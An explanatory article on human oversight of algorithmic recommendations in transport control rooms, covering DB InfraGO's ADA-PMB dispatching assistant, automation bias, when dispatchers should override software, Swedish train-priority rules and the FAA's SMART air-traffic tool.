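# Human oversight and accountability when transport staff act on algorithmic recommendations

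## Who decides, what the software recommends, and what it leaves out

Under human oversight of algorithmic recommendations, software proposes an action, which takes effect only if a person on duty accepts it. This arrangement is common in transport control rooms, where software suggests which train should go first through a junction, how to keep two aircraft apart or which ambulance to send. Here, "operator" means the person who decides, never the company that runs the service. Operators override a recommendation when they change or reject it and act on their own judgement.

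Some of this software learns from data, and some follows rules that engineers wrote decades ago. The older kind has the longest record of overrides, accidents and court cases, and there is reason to think the lessons from that record also apply to the newer kind. Kaliardos (2022), in *Enough Fluff*, a paper from the US Federal Aviation Administration, argues that the basic principles of how people work with automation are the same for AI as for other automation. He makes an exception for machine learning, which is often a black box, so the operator may get a recommendation without the reasons for it.

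### One decision on a German railway

DB InfraGO, the company that manages most of Germany's rail network, began piloting a dispatching assistant called ADA-PMB in 2020. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) illustrates the assistant's advice with two trains approaching a station, a slower one that is on time and a faster one that is three minutes late. The question is whether the slower train should wait at the station and let the faster one past.

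The software starts from a snapshot of where the trains are, what the timetable requires and which tracks are closed. It has up to 60 seconds to search for a plan that covers every train in the area, often over the next 20 minutes. It then compares the plan with how the trains have moved during the search. For these two trains, it recommends an overtake. In the pilot version, the recommendation appears in a separate window beside the main control system, with the train numbers, the place and the time left to act.

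The train dispatcher, who oversees a long stretch of line, reads the recommendation and then looks up the same two trains on the main system. If the overtaking looks reasonable, the dispatcher telephones the signaller in charge of that station, who covers a smaller area and often knows it better. According to Richta (2025), the signaller checks that the move is safe and carries it out.

Bad advice to train dispatchers makes trains late or favours one train company over another, but it should not cause a collision. Hannah Richta, who heads the work on ADA-PMB, explained in Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* (2025) that hard-wired protocols in the signalling centres prevent dispatchers and signallers from authorising an unsafe movement. By contrast, if an air traffic controller accepts a recommendation for a bad turn, no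 hardware on the ground stops the pilot from flying it.

The division of labour also varies by location. Parts of the line from Munich to Lindau have no separate dispatcher, so the signaller alone receives the advice, judges it, makes the safety check and sets the route.

Zieger and Richta report that the telephone procedure leads dispatchers to leave recommendations unused, especially when many trains are in conflict at once, which is the situation DB InfraGO built the tool for. The company plans to let the dispatcher accept a recommendation with a click and the signaller confirm it with another, so that the two speak only when they disagree. In November 2025 Richta expected the full version by the end of 2027.

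Other operators have more time than this dispatcher, or much less. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart within one block of airspace, and may have several minutes to resolve a conflict or less than one. Traffic flow managers, who ration access to crowded airports and airspace across a region or a whole country, work hours ahead. Metro dispatchers handle trains that may run only a couple of minutes apart. An emergency call-taker has to judge how serious a case is while the caller is still talking, and the dispatcher who then picks an ambulance crew may have only seconds to do it. Some road operators adjust signal timings over a rush hour, while others remotely advise a driverless car that has stopped in traffic.

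### Four degrees of automation

Software can do less than recommend an action, or more. An alert draws attention to a problem and leaves the solution to the operator, like the warning symbol that marks a conflict between trains in DB InfraGO's planned display. A recommendation adds a proposed action. At the next level, the software acts after a set time unless the operator vetoes the action. A traffic-signal system, for example, might switch to a new plan after a countdown unless the control centre cancels it. Under full automation, the software acts without waiting for the operator, as when it hands an aircraft over from one controller's sector to the next.

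The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) uses a finer scale of ten levels, from no computer assistance to a computer that acts and ignores the human. Levels two to five are recommendations, level six gives the human a veto, and levels seven to ten are forms of full automation. Alerts belong to a separate scale for information gathering. Kaliardos distrusts all such scales because an aircraft may have hundreds of functions, each automated in its own way, and a single level for the whole machine hides nearly everything an engineer or regulator would need to know. He is right about whole machines and whole control rooms, so it is safer to apply the four terms to one function at a time.

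The difference between recommending an action and carrying it out unless the operator vetoes it matters most when the operator is busy. If a dispatcher is too stretched to review the software's output, a recommendation has no effect, but an action subject to veto goes ahead. Overload left ADA-PMB's advice unused, and under a veto design all of that advice would have been carried out unexamined.

For tasks with much uncertainty and risk, the National Research Council's panel advised that automation should at most suggest a preferred option. It also wanted the operator to carry out the suggestion by hand or by voice, because this encourages the operator to review it. DB InfraGO's plan fits poorly with that advice. The phone call is slow, but a dispatcher who has to pass on an overtaking to a colleague must at least understand what it involves, while a click requires much less attention.

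### What the software optimises

Behind a recommendation like the overtaking there is usually an objective function: a single number that the software tries to make as small or as large as possible. For ADA-PMB the number is the total delay of trains at their customer stops within the area, taking train priorities into account. In simplified form the software looks for the plan that minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_s w_i \, d_{i,s}$$

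where $d_{i,s}$ is the delay of train $i$ at stop $s$ and $w_i$ is a weight for that train's priority.

Tools with different goals can give different advice. Deutsche Bahn, DB InfraGO's parent group, has also developed a tool called KI Dispo for dispatchers who work for train companies. *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (Richta and Deutsch, 2024) gives its goal as punctuality for passengers, whereas ADA-PMB's goal is punctuality across the network. If a regional train waits five minutes for forty people changing from a late express, passenger punctuality may improve while network delay gets worse. The two tools could then recommend opposite actions without either malfunctioning.

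A hard constraint is a condition that no action may break, whatever the benefit. For example, two trains may not occupy the same section of track at once, so the calculation excludes any plan in which they do, however many minutes it would save.

An omitted consideration is something that bears on the right decision but is absent from the software's data, objective function and constraints. ADA-PMB leaves out rosters, partly because the data are unavailable, so it does not account for two journeys needing the same driver or the same set of carriages. The legal limit on driving hours is also a hard constraint on the railway but is missing from the software. Its recommendation to hold the slower train would therefore be the same whether the driver was close to that limit or had just come on shift. The dispatcher may know that the driver is close to the limit. An omitted consideration justifies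 an override only if following the recommendation would break a hard constraint or if the consideration outweighs the benefit of following it.

The software also leaves out any delay that falls after the 20 minutes are up or beyond the last station in the area. DB InfraGO reduces the problem by passing results from one area to the next, but only in the direction the trains are travelling, and Zieger and Richta acknowledge that the outcome is not necessarily the best one for the network as a whole. Even within a single area, the recommendations may not be the best possible, because the software issues them if the plan is provably within 10% of the best one.

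### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following recommendations that the operator should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting ones that the operator should have followed. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely. Over-reliance and under-reliance are hard to measure from a control room's records because measuring them requires knowing what the right decision was.

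Richta counts 7,183 cases in Frankfurt in which staff followed ADA-PMB's advice on the order in which trains should merge onto a shared track, and 3,048 in which they did not. Trains that ran in the recommended order did about 100 seconds better on average on DB InfraGO's measure of performance against the timetable. Because staff chose which advice to follow, this difference does not show that most of the 3,048 rejections were mistakes. If they tended to reject advice when they knew something the software did not, following it in those cases might have gained nothing. The effect also varied a great deal by location and was weak at Frankfurt's main station.

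The best-known cause of over-reliance is that good software rarely fails. People watching for rare events become less ready to notice them. The National Research Council cites a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people were worse at detecting failures of a consistently reliable automated system than when they did the same task by hand. The effect was strongest when they had several tasks at once. The Council also describes a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite navigation failed without obvious sign. The ship drifted slowly off course, and the crew did not check the other sources that would have shown its position.

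False alarms have the opposite effect, making operators doubt real warnings too, and even a very accurate warning system can produce a lot of them. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that catches 999 of every 1,000 real hazards and sounds in only 5.9% of harmless situations. If one situation in 1,000 is hazardous, then 100,000 situations include 100 real hazards, nearly all of which set off the alarm, and 99,900 harmless situations, which set it off about 5,900 times. Only about one alarm in 60 is real. Pilots started to distrust early collision-avoidance and ground-proximity warnings after too many false alarms.

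The effect of workload is less clear. Parasuraman's result suggests that busy people check less and so accept more. In 1972, however, H. W. Sinaiko had found that people let the computer assign most tasks when loads were light and overrode it far more often when loads were heavy. The dispatchers who ignored ADA-PMB under stress seem to have behaved like Sinaiko's subjects. One explanation that would fit both findings is that busy operators do whatever takes the least effort. They would leave the software alone when it carries on by itself, but ignore its advice and do what worked last time when using it means reading a second screen and making a phone call.

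The last classic cause is loss of skill, because an operator who can no longer solve a problem without the software has no solution of their own to compare with its recommendation.

### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the standard account of this problem. She begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are the hard cases, and operators no longer handle the easy ones that used to keep them in practice.

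Manual skill fades with disuse, and so does the knowledge needed to work out a response to something new, because people retain it by using it and seeing what happens. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a detailed picture of what is currently happening. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system in a hurry doesn't have that time.

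Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it weighs more factors, and does so faster, than a person can. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. More fundamentally, Bainbridge questions what standard an operator should use to judge the computer if the company installed it because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

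She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. She suggests that staff control the system by hand for part of every shift, or practise on simulators where that is impractical.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument with examples and little measurement, and it fits some jobs better than others. Her typical operator sits idle until an alarm sounds, whereas a train dispatcher receives a stream of recommendations and must respond to each. That keeps the dispatcher alert but may not preserve skill. Bainbridge remarks that people following advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. DB InfraGO may be close to that point.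 Richta and Deutsch list the loss of expertise as experienced staff leave among dispatching's problems, so many of the people judging ADA-PMB's advice in ten years may never have dispatched without it.

The National Research Council was concerned that automation in air traffic control could leave controllers too little time to recover when something fails. Automation lets more aircraft into the same airspace, which shortens the time available, while loss of skill and awareness lengthens the time controllers need. The panel called its curve for the time needed plausible but hypothetical, and it asked for studies of how quickly people respond to unexpected emergencies.

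More training and better displays are the usual remedies. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes its problem worse, to the way human-factors engineering relies on training, procedures, design and automation.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the dispatcher accepts the recommendation to let a faster train overtake a slower one. The slower train waits, its driver reaches the legal limit on working hours before the terminus, and the passengers are stuck on board for the evening. The question of who was responsible can mean four different things.

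It can mean who did the task. The dispatcher made the decision and the signaller set the route.

"Who decides" can also mean who has to explain the decision. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to judge it, and to bear the consequences. The dispatcher may have to explain the overtaking to a manager. DB InfraGO answers to the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which rigorously checks that ADA-PMB does not favour Deutsche Bahn's own trains, according to Railway Gazette International. Zieger and Richta rejected machine learning as the software's core method partly because its solutions are hard to explain, and a network manager that must not discriminate between train companies needs to be able to show why one train went first.

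Then there is the question of who pays. Civil liability for harm often falls on the employer, even where the mistake was an employee's.

Individual staff members can be held criminally liable. Many transport organisations try to limit punishment through a "just culture". Under this policy, staff are not punished for honest mistakes they report, but are punished for gross negligence or wilful violations, though prosecutors do not have to follow an employer's policy.

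The same event can have a different answer to each question. The signaller may have set the route, the dispatcher may have to explain it, the company may pay, and nobody may be punished. Full automation transfers the first kind of responsibility to software, but the other three cannot be transferred and stay with people and companies. Theories differ on which people or companies should be blamed.

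## When an override is justified: a rule worked through on two trains

Bainbridge asked how an operator should judge the computer. One answer is that the operator should ask what the software left out, and whether that is enough to change its recommendation. The software has already compared the options on the things it measures, probably better than a person could in the time available, so the operator does not need to repeat that work.

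This gives a rule with two steps. The operator starts by discarding every option that breaks a hard constraint, including constraints that are missing from the software. If that removes the recommended option, the operator overrides. If the recommended option survives, the operator compares it with the best remaining alternative and overrides if

$$\sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,v_k > L + c$$

$L$ is the modelled loss, meaning how much worse the alternative scores on the software's own objective function. Each $k$ is an omitted consideration, such as a missed connection, and $v_k$ is the harm it would do, in the same units as $L$. The harm has probability $p_k$ if the operator follows the recommendation and $q_k$ if the operator overrides it. $c$ is the loss from any further time spent deciding, because trains may stand still while the dispatcher thinks or makes a call. It excludes time already spent,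 which is lost either way.

The rule assumes that the software's figure for $L$ is correct. If the dispatcher knows that a delay figure in the system is wrong, $L$ is wrong too, and the dispatcher needs to correct it before making the comparison.

### The last connection

In this invented example, two trains approach a junction and only one can go first. The software recommends sending train A ahead of train B, which gets A's 300 passengers home six minutes earlier, a gain of 1,800 passenger-minutes. Train B has enough slack to reach its final stop on time anyway, so the software counts no loss for train B. But 40 of B's passengers want to change at the next station to the last train of the evening on a branch line. If they miss it, they will wait 60 minutes for a replacement bus, a loss of 2,400 passenger-minutes.

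If sending B first would certainly save the connection, and deciding costs nothing, the override pays when

$$p \times 2{,}400 > 1{,}800, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.75$$

The dispatcher should therefore follow the software unless the chance of a missed connection is above 75%. The threshold is this high, even though the possible loss to the 40 (2,400 minutes) is larger than the gain to the 300 (1,800 minutes), because an override gives up a certain gain to prevent a loss that might not happen.

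Small changes raise the threshold further. If arranging the override holds up train A for one more minute, $c$ is 300 passenger-minutes and the threshold becomes 87.5%. If there is a 10% chance that the passengers miss the connection even when B goes first, the threshold is 85% before counting any time taken to arrange the override.

The dispatcher could also phone the branch-line platform to find out whether the connection will hold. If the chance of missing it looks like 50%, the best choice without the call is to follow the software, with an expected loss of 1,200 passenger-minutes. With a certain answer, the dispatcher would override only in the half of cases where the connection would be missed, saving 600 passenger-minutes each time. The call therefore saves 300 on average, equal to one minute of train A's time. The saving is largest when the decision is closest, at 75%, where it reaches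 450 passenger-minutes, or a minute and a half of train A's time. At 90% it is only 180. The dispatcher may also learn of an option better than either order, such as a branch train that can wait five minutes.

### The driver's hours

Now suppose the connection is safe, but waiting for train A would put B's driver over the legal limit on working hours before the train reaches the terminus. The software still shows a gain of 1,800 passenger-minutes for sending A first. The dispatcher rejects that plan regardless of the size of the gain.

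American dispatchers face a similar problem. Roth, Malsch and Multer observed and interviewed staff at two dispatch centres in 1998 for *Understanding How Train Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains* (2001). When a crew was close to its 12-hour duty limit, dispatchers might delay another train to get that crew's train through faster. They also warned the chief dispatcher, who looked for a relief crew. A relief driver waiting halfway would make the software's order legal again, so the dispatcher should reject the plan as it stands, then check whether a small change like this would fix it.

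Any train can get stuck behind a broken signal, so every plan carries some chance of putting a driver over the limit. A rule that allowed no such chance would rule out every plan. The company or the regulator should therefore set a margin in advance, for example that each driver's expected finish must leave 15 minutes to spare. If the dispatcher can shrink the margin whenever 300 people are waiting, it is no longer a hard constraint.

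### How much a suspicion is worth

Dispatchers can't always put a number on $p$. Often they just have a feeling that the advice is wrong, and the value of that feeling depends on how often the advice is wrong to begin with. Suppose that 5% of recommendations are wrong, and that an operator suspects 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. These figures are also invented. Out of 1,000 recommendations:

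| | Operator suspects | Operator does not suspect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 suspicions (27%) are correct. Warning systems have the same false-alarm problem, but here the false alarms come from the operator. An operator who overrides on every suspicion rejects bad advice 35 times and good advice 95 times. Overriding on suspicion alone is therefore justified only if following bad advice does more than 95/35, or about 2.7, times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

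At the junction, following the software when the connection will break loses 2,400 passenger-minutes. Overriding it would have lost 1,800, so the mistake adds 600. Rejecting the software when the connection would have held adds 1,800. The ratio of the first mistake to the second is one third, far below the 2.7 needed to justify an override. For an air traffic controller who suspects that a recommended turn leads towards another aircraft and has a safe alternative, the harm from following bad advice may be thousands of times greater than the harm from rejecting good advice, so a faint suspicion is enough to justify an override.

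A further check helps a lot if it is independent. If a colleague with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate is also suspicious, the chance that the advice is wrong rises from 27% to 72%. Two people looking at the same screen tend to make the same mistakes, so the colleague should have different information, like the signaller at the station.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) applies the same kind of arithmetic to the design question of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Its criterion requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and the frequency of failures. A control room would struggle to supply most of these figures, including the share of recommendations that are wrong.

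The share of suspicions that are correct also falls as the software improves. If only 1% of its advice is wrong and the operator is as perceptive as before, only about 7% of suspicions are correct, and the cost ratio has to exceed 14 to justify an override. Operators who learned to trust their instincts on the old version will then override too often.

### Sweden's rule for late trains

This calculation takes time and data. According to Josyula's *Machine learning based decision-support for train traffic disturbance management* (2024), Swedish train dispatchers often have about a minute to compare their options in a disturbance, and those at the Malmö control centre replanned the timetable with a pen on printed graphs. A simple priority rule substitutes for the calculation.

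Sweden's rule gives priority to trains running on time. Trafikverket's *Network Statement 2027* (2025), the national transport administration's terms for using its tracks from 13 December 2026, explains that late or early trains should not disturb punctual ones. At the invented junction, B would go first if it were on time and A were late, and the 40 passengers would probably make their connection. If A were on time and B late, A would go first. The number of passengers and the chance of a missed connection make no difference.

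Dispatchers may depart from the rule for "special reasons", such as serious disruption, or if the traffic situation clearly calls for something else. The rule also does not apply where it would have "unreasonable consequences for the traffic as a whole". A train company can ask Trafikverket to favour some of its trains because of connections or tight use of rolling stock, but it has to name the trains that will give way in exchange. It must do both by the time it applies for track capacity. A known connection can therefore be included in the rule well before the evening when it matters, so the dispatcher does not have to remember it.

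Josyula objects that dispatchers who favour punctual trains never consider some better plans. Letting a late train go first can stop its delay from spreading. *Train Dispatcher*, a tool from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, looks for the plan with the least total delay across all trains instead of routinely sending late trains last.

In the MATRIX project (January 2023 to January 2024), Josyula tried to develop software to decide which train should go first. He used about 18,000 simulated disturbances on the line between Karlskrona, Hässleholm and Malmö, which produced 194,863 conflicts between pairs of trains. An existing algorithm had resolved each conflict with the aim of minimising total delay at final stops, counting only delays of more than three minutes. Josyula trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on three quarters of the conflicts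 and tested it on the rest. It chose the same train as the algorithm in 96.77% of the test cases. Always sending the train that was due first at the conflict point would have matched the algorithm in 83.13% of them.

The 96.77% measures agreement with another program. Josyula assumed that decision makers would prefer the algorithm's choices and left crew and rolling-stock schedules out of the study, so a model with a perfect score could still send a driver over the legal limit. The test was also easier than it sounds because conflicts from the same disturbance appeared in both the training and the test data, so the model had sometimes already learned from part of the situation it was tested on.

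In one of his scenarios, train 1279 loses 15 minutes near Eslöv and gets in the way of train 1083. The model recommended with 100% confidence that the late train go first, the reverse of the usual Swedish priority. Josyula calculated how much each input had contributed to this advice. The largest contribution came from train 1279 being due first, a position in which it had gone first in 79.4% of its conflicts in the training data. A dispatcher could use this to check that the model was consistent with past simulations, but not to judge whether 1279 should go first this time.

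Even tools that minimise delay can recommend different plans, depending on which delays they count. Törnquist Krasemann (2015), in *Configuration of an optimization-based decision support for railway traffic management*, compared two objective functions on the Iron Ore line in northern Sweden. One counted delays of more than three minutes at trains' final stations, and the other also counted them at commercial stops along the way. The two produced quite different plans. Neither objective function rewarded moving early trains forward, so neither plan always did so. At the invented junction, a tool that counts only delays at final stations would not count the broken connection at all, while one that also counts delays at intermediate stops might register B's late arrival but not the hour's wait on the platform.

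### Can everything have a price?

If connections and crew hours keep falling outside the objective function, the obvious remedy is to put them in. Engineers can turn a hard constraint into a penalty, so that the software minimises

$$D + \lambda B$$

where $D$ is total delay, $B$ is the number of breaches and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. With $\lambda$ at 10,000 passenger-minutes, the software would not put a driver over the limit to save 1,800. It would do so to save 18,000, for instance by sparing 3,000 passengers a six-minute delay.

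Someone who favours pricing will see that as a strength. It seems odd to delay people, no matter how many, to spare one driver ten minutes of overtime. A price also makes the trade-off visible and applies it the same way every evening. The tolerance for uncertain breaches already implies a price, since a railway that accepts a small risk of a breach to run more trains has shown roughly how much service it will give up to avoid one.

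Governments even put a monetary value on preventing a death. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Transport ministries use such figures to decide which safety schemes to fund.

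This argument works well for the people who design the software or write the law, but it is much weaker for the dispatcher. A ministry that values a statistical life is choosing between small risks to people it cannot identify, and it does so in public with time to think. That does not permit staff to break a safety rule whenever the calculation favours it. A limit on working hours is useful partly because a little overtime nearly always looks worthwhile at the time. If engineers set $\lambda$ so high that no possible delay outweighs it, the limit becomes a hard constraint again. The mathematics can therefore represent the limit as a penalty or as a hard constraint, and the disagreement is about who has the authority to grant exceptions.

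Some philosophers object more deeply to pricing because they think certain options are incommensurable, meaning that they "lack a common measure" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Andersson and Hsieh 2025), uses the term for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. The main argument that such options are possible is the small-improvement argument. In Joseph Raz's version, a person can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the two are not equally good.

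The same test works at the junction. Suppose one order of trains saves 300 people six minutes each, the other spares 40 people an hour on a dark platform, and a dispatcher who knows all the facts thinks neither is better. Then the software finds a way for the first order to save each of the 300 another 20 seconds. If the dispatcher still thinks neither order is better, the two were not equal, because the extra 20 seconds would have made the first order better if they had been.

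One reply is that a complete ranking exists but the dispatcher doesn't know enough to give it. John Broome and others think the problem is that "better" is vague and has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Ruth Chang accepts the argument but thinks it shows there is a fourth relation, "on a par", in which two options are comparable though neither is better and they are not equal. The vagueness reply seems the most natural one for trains, because nobody has fixed exactly how much worse a minute on the platform is than a minute in a seat. But the dispatcher's problem is much the same on all these views, because any exact figure would be more precise than what anyone knows or has decided.

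However, incommensurability is a poor defence of hard constraints. Philosophers say that one thing trumps another when any amount of the first outweighs any amount of the second, and Andersson and Hsieh point out that this is compatible with measuring both exactly. A legal limit on driving hours is closer to trumping. It applies whatever the benefit of exceeding it, so the dispatcher has nothing to weigh. Incommensurability matters afterwards, when the dispatcher chooses among the legal options.

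Choices that are each defensible can together be worse than doing nothing. One common view of rational choice is that picking any option is justified as long as no other is better. On that view, either order at the junction is acceptable, and the dispatcher may as well save time by following the software. But suppose one dispatcher holds train A for six minutes to protect the connection, and at the next junction a colleague lets A overtake B to win the time back. The 40 passengers then miss their train after all. Broome argues that an individual who has made a choice should stick to it or openly disown it. In a control room with several people on shift, a published priority rule helps staff do this.

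In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) applies the problem to software that pursues several goals at once. Such software usually combines the goals into a weighted sum, which assumes that any two options can be ranked. The alternative is to list the Pareto front, the options that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. At the junction, that list would contain both orders whether they were equally good or incommensurable, and even if one were clearly better overall.

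Wang suggests running many versions of the software with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard if they disagree. In the invented case, the versions might count a minute on the platform as anything from one to three minutes of ordinary delay. They would then all recommend sending A first if the chance of a missed connection was below 25%, and B first if it was above 75%. In between they would disagree, so the single threshold would become a wide band, which the software could show the dispatcher instead of a confident recommendation. Wang has not tested the method in practice, and concedes that software should not hand every hard choice back to a person when decisions are fast. A dispatcher with a minute to decide might reasonably want a default.

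Vague legal standards are hard to turn into numbers for another reason. An engineer could look at past decisions and conclude that consequences become "unreasonable" for Swedish traffic at, say, 500 minutes of total delay. The software would then apply that threshold to situations nobody had in mind when choosing it, which are the situations the exception is meant for. If a train company complained, whoever judged the complaint would ask what was reasonable that evening and would not be bound by the engineer's figure.

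### Facts that only the dispatcher knows

Prices don't help if the software lacks the facts to apply them to. Roth and colleagues found that a train's progress depended on the weather, the locomotive engineer's temperament and which passengers were boarding, since older people might take longer. Experienced dispatchers allowed for these things from memory. Their displays showed only which section a train was in, not its exact position. Sections were 5 to 20 miles long, and a train could stand still in one for a long time without the dispatcher knowing.

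Better sensors and data links should shorten the list of omitted considerations. A satellite receiver can locate a train, and a link to the roster can supply the driver's hours. The list won't disappear, because some facts reach the control room only when somebody phones.

Computer scientists have studied how to divide decisions between a model and a person who know different things. In "learning to defer", a model learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) traces the approach to David Madras and colleagues, whose 2018 method compared the model's confidence with the human's and passed on cases the human was likely to judge more accurately.

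That can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the right answer depends on two facts, and the model has only one while the expert has only the other. Even a perfect referee, who always picks whichever is right, fails when both are wrong. Somebody who had both facts could do better. Similarly, at the junction, the software has the figure of 1,800 passenger-minutes and the dispatcher knows about the connection. The override rule combines both facts, whereas deferral would choose between the software and the dispatcher.

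For that to work, the dispatcher has to see how much is at stake. Josyula's design would show about 64% confidence for train A and 36% for train B. Those percentages are the model's estimate of how likely the algorithm is to choose each train. They don't show whether the wrong order loses 50 passenger-minutes or 5,000, so a dispatcher who knows about the connection needs $L$.

Designers may be able to decide what else to display without first learning what dispatchers know. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proves that if software can show only some of its data, the selection that is best for a person with no private information also gives the best guarantee in the worst case, whatever the person knows. The proof assumes that the person draws the correct conclusions from what the software selected, which is hard for a dispatcher to do in one minute.

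Deferral systems also have to learn how good their human experts are, even though the experts' performance can change. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that its analysis does not cover changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability. Both are common in a control room, where experienced people retire and everyone is busiest when most trains are late. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes a method that caps the share of cases sent to people. A railway could use such a cap to send dispatchers only the conflicts they have time to examine, starting with those where a phone call is most likely to change the decision.

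## The FAA's SMART tool: AI advice on air traffic flow across the United States

People who plan the flow of air traffic usually have hours to compare their options, while Swedish train dispatchers may have a minute. In the United States, several of these planners now look in turn at advice from the same software, called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, began using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. It extended the software to the whole country seven weeks later, while members of Congress were still asking how the agency had tested it and who could overrule it.

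### What SMART recommends

Airlines and the FAA often plan from different data, so they may not discover that their plans conflict until an aircraft is at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* gives this as a reason for the new software. SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to forecast where too many aircraft will need the same runway or block of airspace. It suggests other routes or departure times, and updates its forecasts and suggestions throughout the day.

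The FAA expects some of the gains to come from managing traffic better around storms. It currently closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), explains that SMART forecasts how the weather will affect traffic over time, so that planners can keep more airspace open.

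The FAA's public descriptions list several aims, including fewer delays, lower fuel use and more capacity, but no single objective function. These aims can conflict. The shortest route may run through the busiest airspace, and holding a flight at the gate saves fuel but makes it leave late. A manager who doesn't know how the software weights these aims can't tell which of them it compromised to save a flight ten minutes.

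When the FAA writes that SMART finds "conflicts", it mostly means demand that exceeds capacity, such as more arrivals in an hour than a runway can take. Controllers use the word for two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. SMART doesn't deal with those conflicts, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A bad recommendation from SMART will usually waste time or fuel.

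SMART could still affect safety indirectly. Planners limit the number of aircraft in a sector, the block of airspace that one controller or a small team handles, because people can only manage so many at once. If SMART overestimates how many aircraft a sector can take, the controllers there end up with too many and have to slow or turn some at short notice.

### From the software to the controller

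Suppose that at noon SMART forecasts a gap between two lines of storms at 3 p.m. and recommends sending twelve flights through it instead of around the storms. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes the steps such a recommendation would go through.

FAA specialists at the SMART centre in Washington first review the recommendation and decide whether to send it to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flow for the whole country. The Command Center passes it to the facility responsible for the airspace, in this case one of the 22 en route centres that handle aircraft between airports. A local manager there accepts or declines it. If the manager accepts, a controller at the centre has twelve aircraft heading for the gap at 3 p.m. and must keep them apart, however wide the gap turns out to be.

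The specialists in Washington can see conditions across the country. The local manager may know that one controller on duty that afternoon has only just qualified, which a staff count would not show. The controller has the most recent information but the fewest options. Declining the plan at noon means that twelve flights take a longer route, while abandoning it at 3 p.m. means turning twelve aircraft in crowded airspace. A doubt that would justify an override at noon may therefore not justify one at 3 p.m.

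The local review can also catch errors the specialists missed. Suppose that 50 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and that the specialists and the local manager, like the invented operators in the earlier calculation, each suspect 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If they judge independently and either can stop a recommendation, four or five of the 50 wrong ones get through. If the manager simply trusts the specialists, 15 get through. However, the independent check also raises the share of right recommendations that are stopped from 10% to 19%.

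The manager may well defer to the advice, because a national office has already approved it and the manager may be checking it against the same forecast.

### Fifty days in Washington

SMART went from contract to daily use in three months. *MODERN SKIES* (2026), an FAA press release of 22 June, announced that the start-up Air Space Intelligence would build both SMART and the larger Command Center system that supplies its data. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years. On 21 September the FAA began using SMART in a limited mode for flights at Washington's three main airports, Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington.

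*FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (Daleo, 2026) reported that the agency then planned to expand SMART gradually to the rest of the country by 2027. On 10 November, however, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres.

It is unclear whether this broke a promise, because descriptions of the planned schedule differ. Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) and more than two dozen other members of Congress wrote in a letter signed on 9 October that they understood the rollout would begin with a 90-day evaluation, followed by nationwide use. Those 90 days would have ended on 20 December. But four days after the letter, her press release *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026) described a plan to expand nationwide within the 90 days. On launch day, the FAA had said only that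 the expansion would be gradual, over several months.

The FAA expanded its use of SMART on day 50 without publishing an evaluation. Those 50 days fell between the summer thunderstorms and the winter snow, so the software got the least testing in the weather where it should help most. They also couldn't show what happens when 22 centres act on the software's advice at once and each sends traffic into its neighbours' airspace.

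### What 180 rerouted flights can show

The FAA released the first results from SMART with the expansion. The tool had helped to reroute 180 flights, or between three and four a day, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The savings total 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons.

The agency's best example was a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. Neither city is near Washington, so either the trial covered more than the three airports or the example came from outside the trial.

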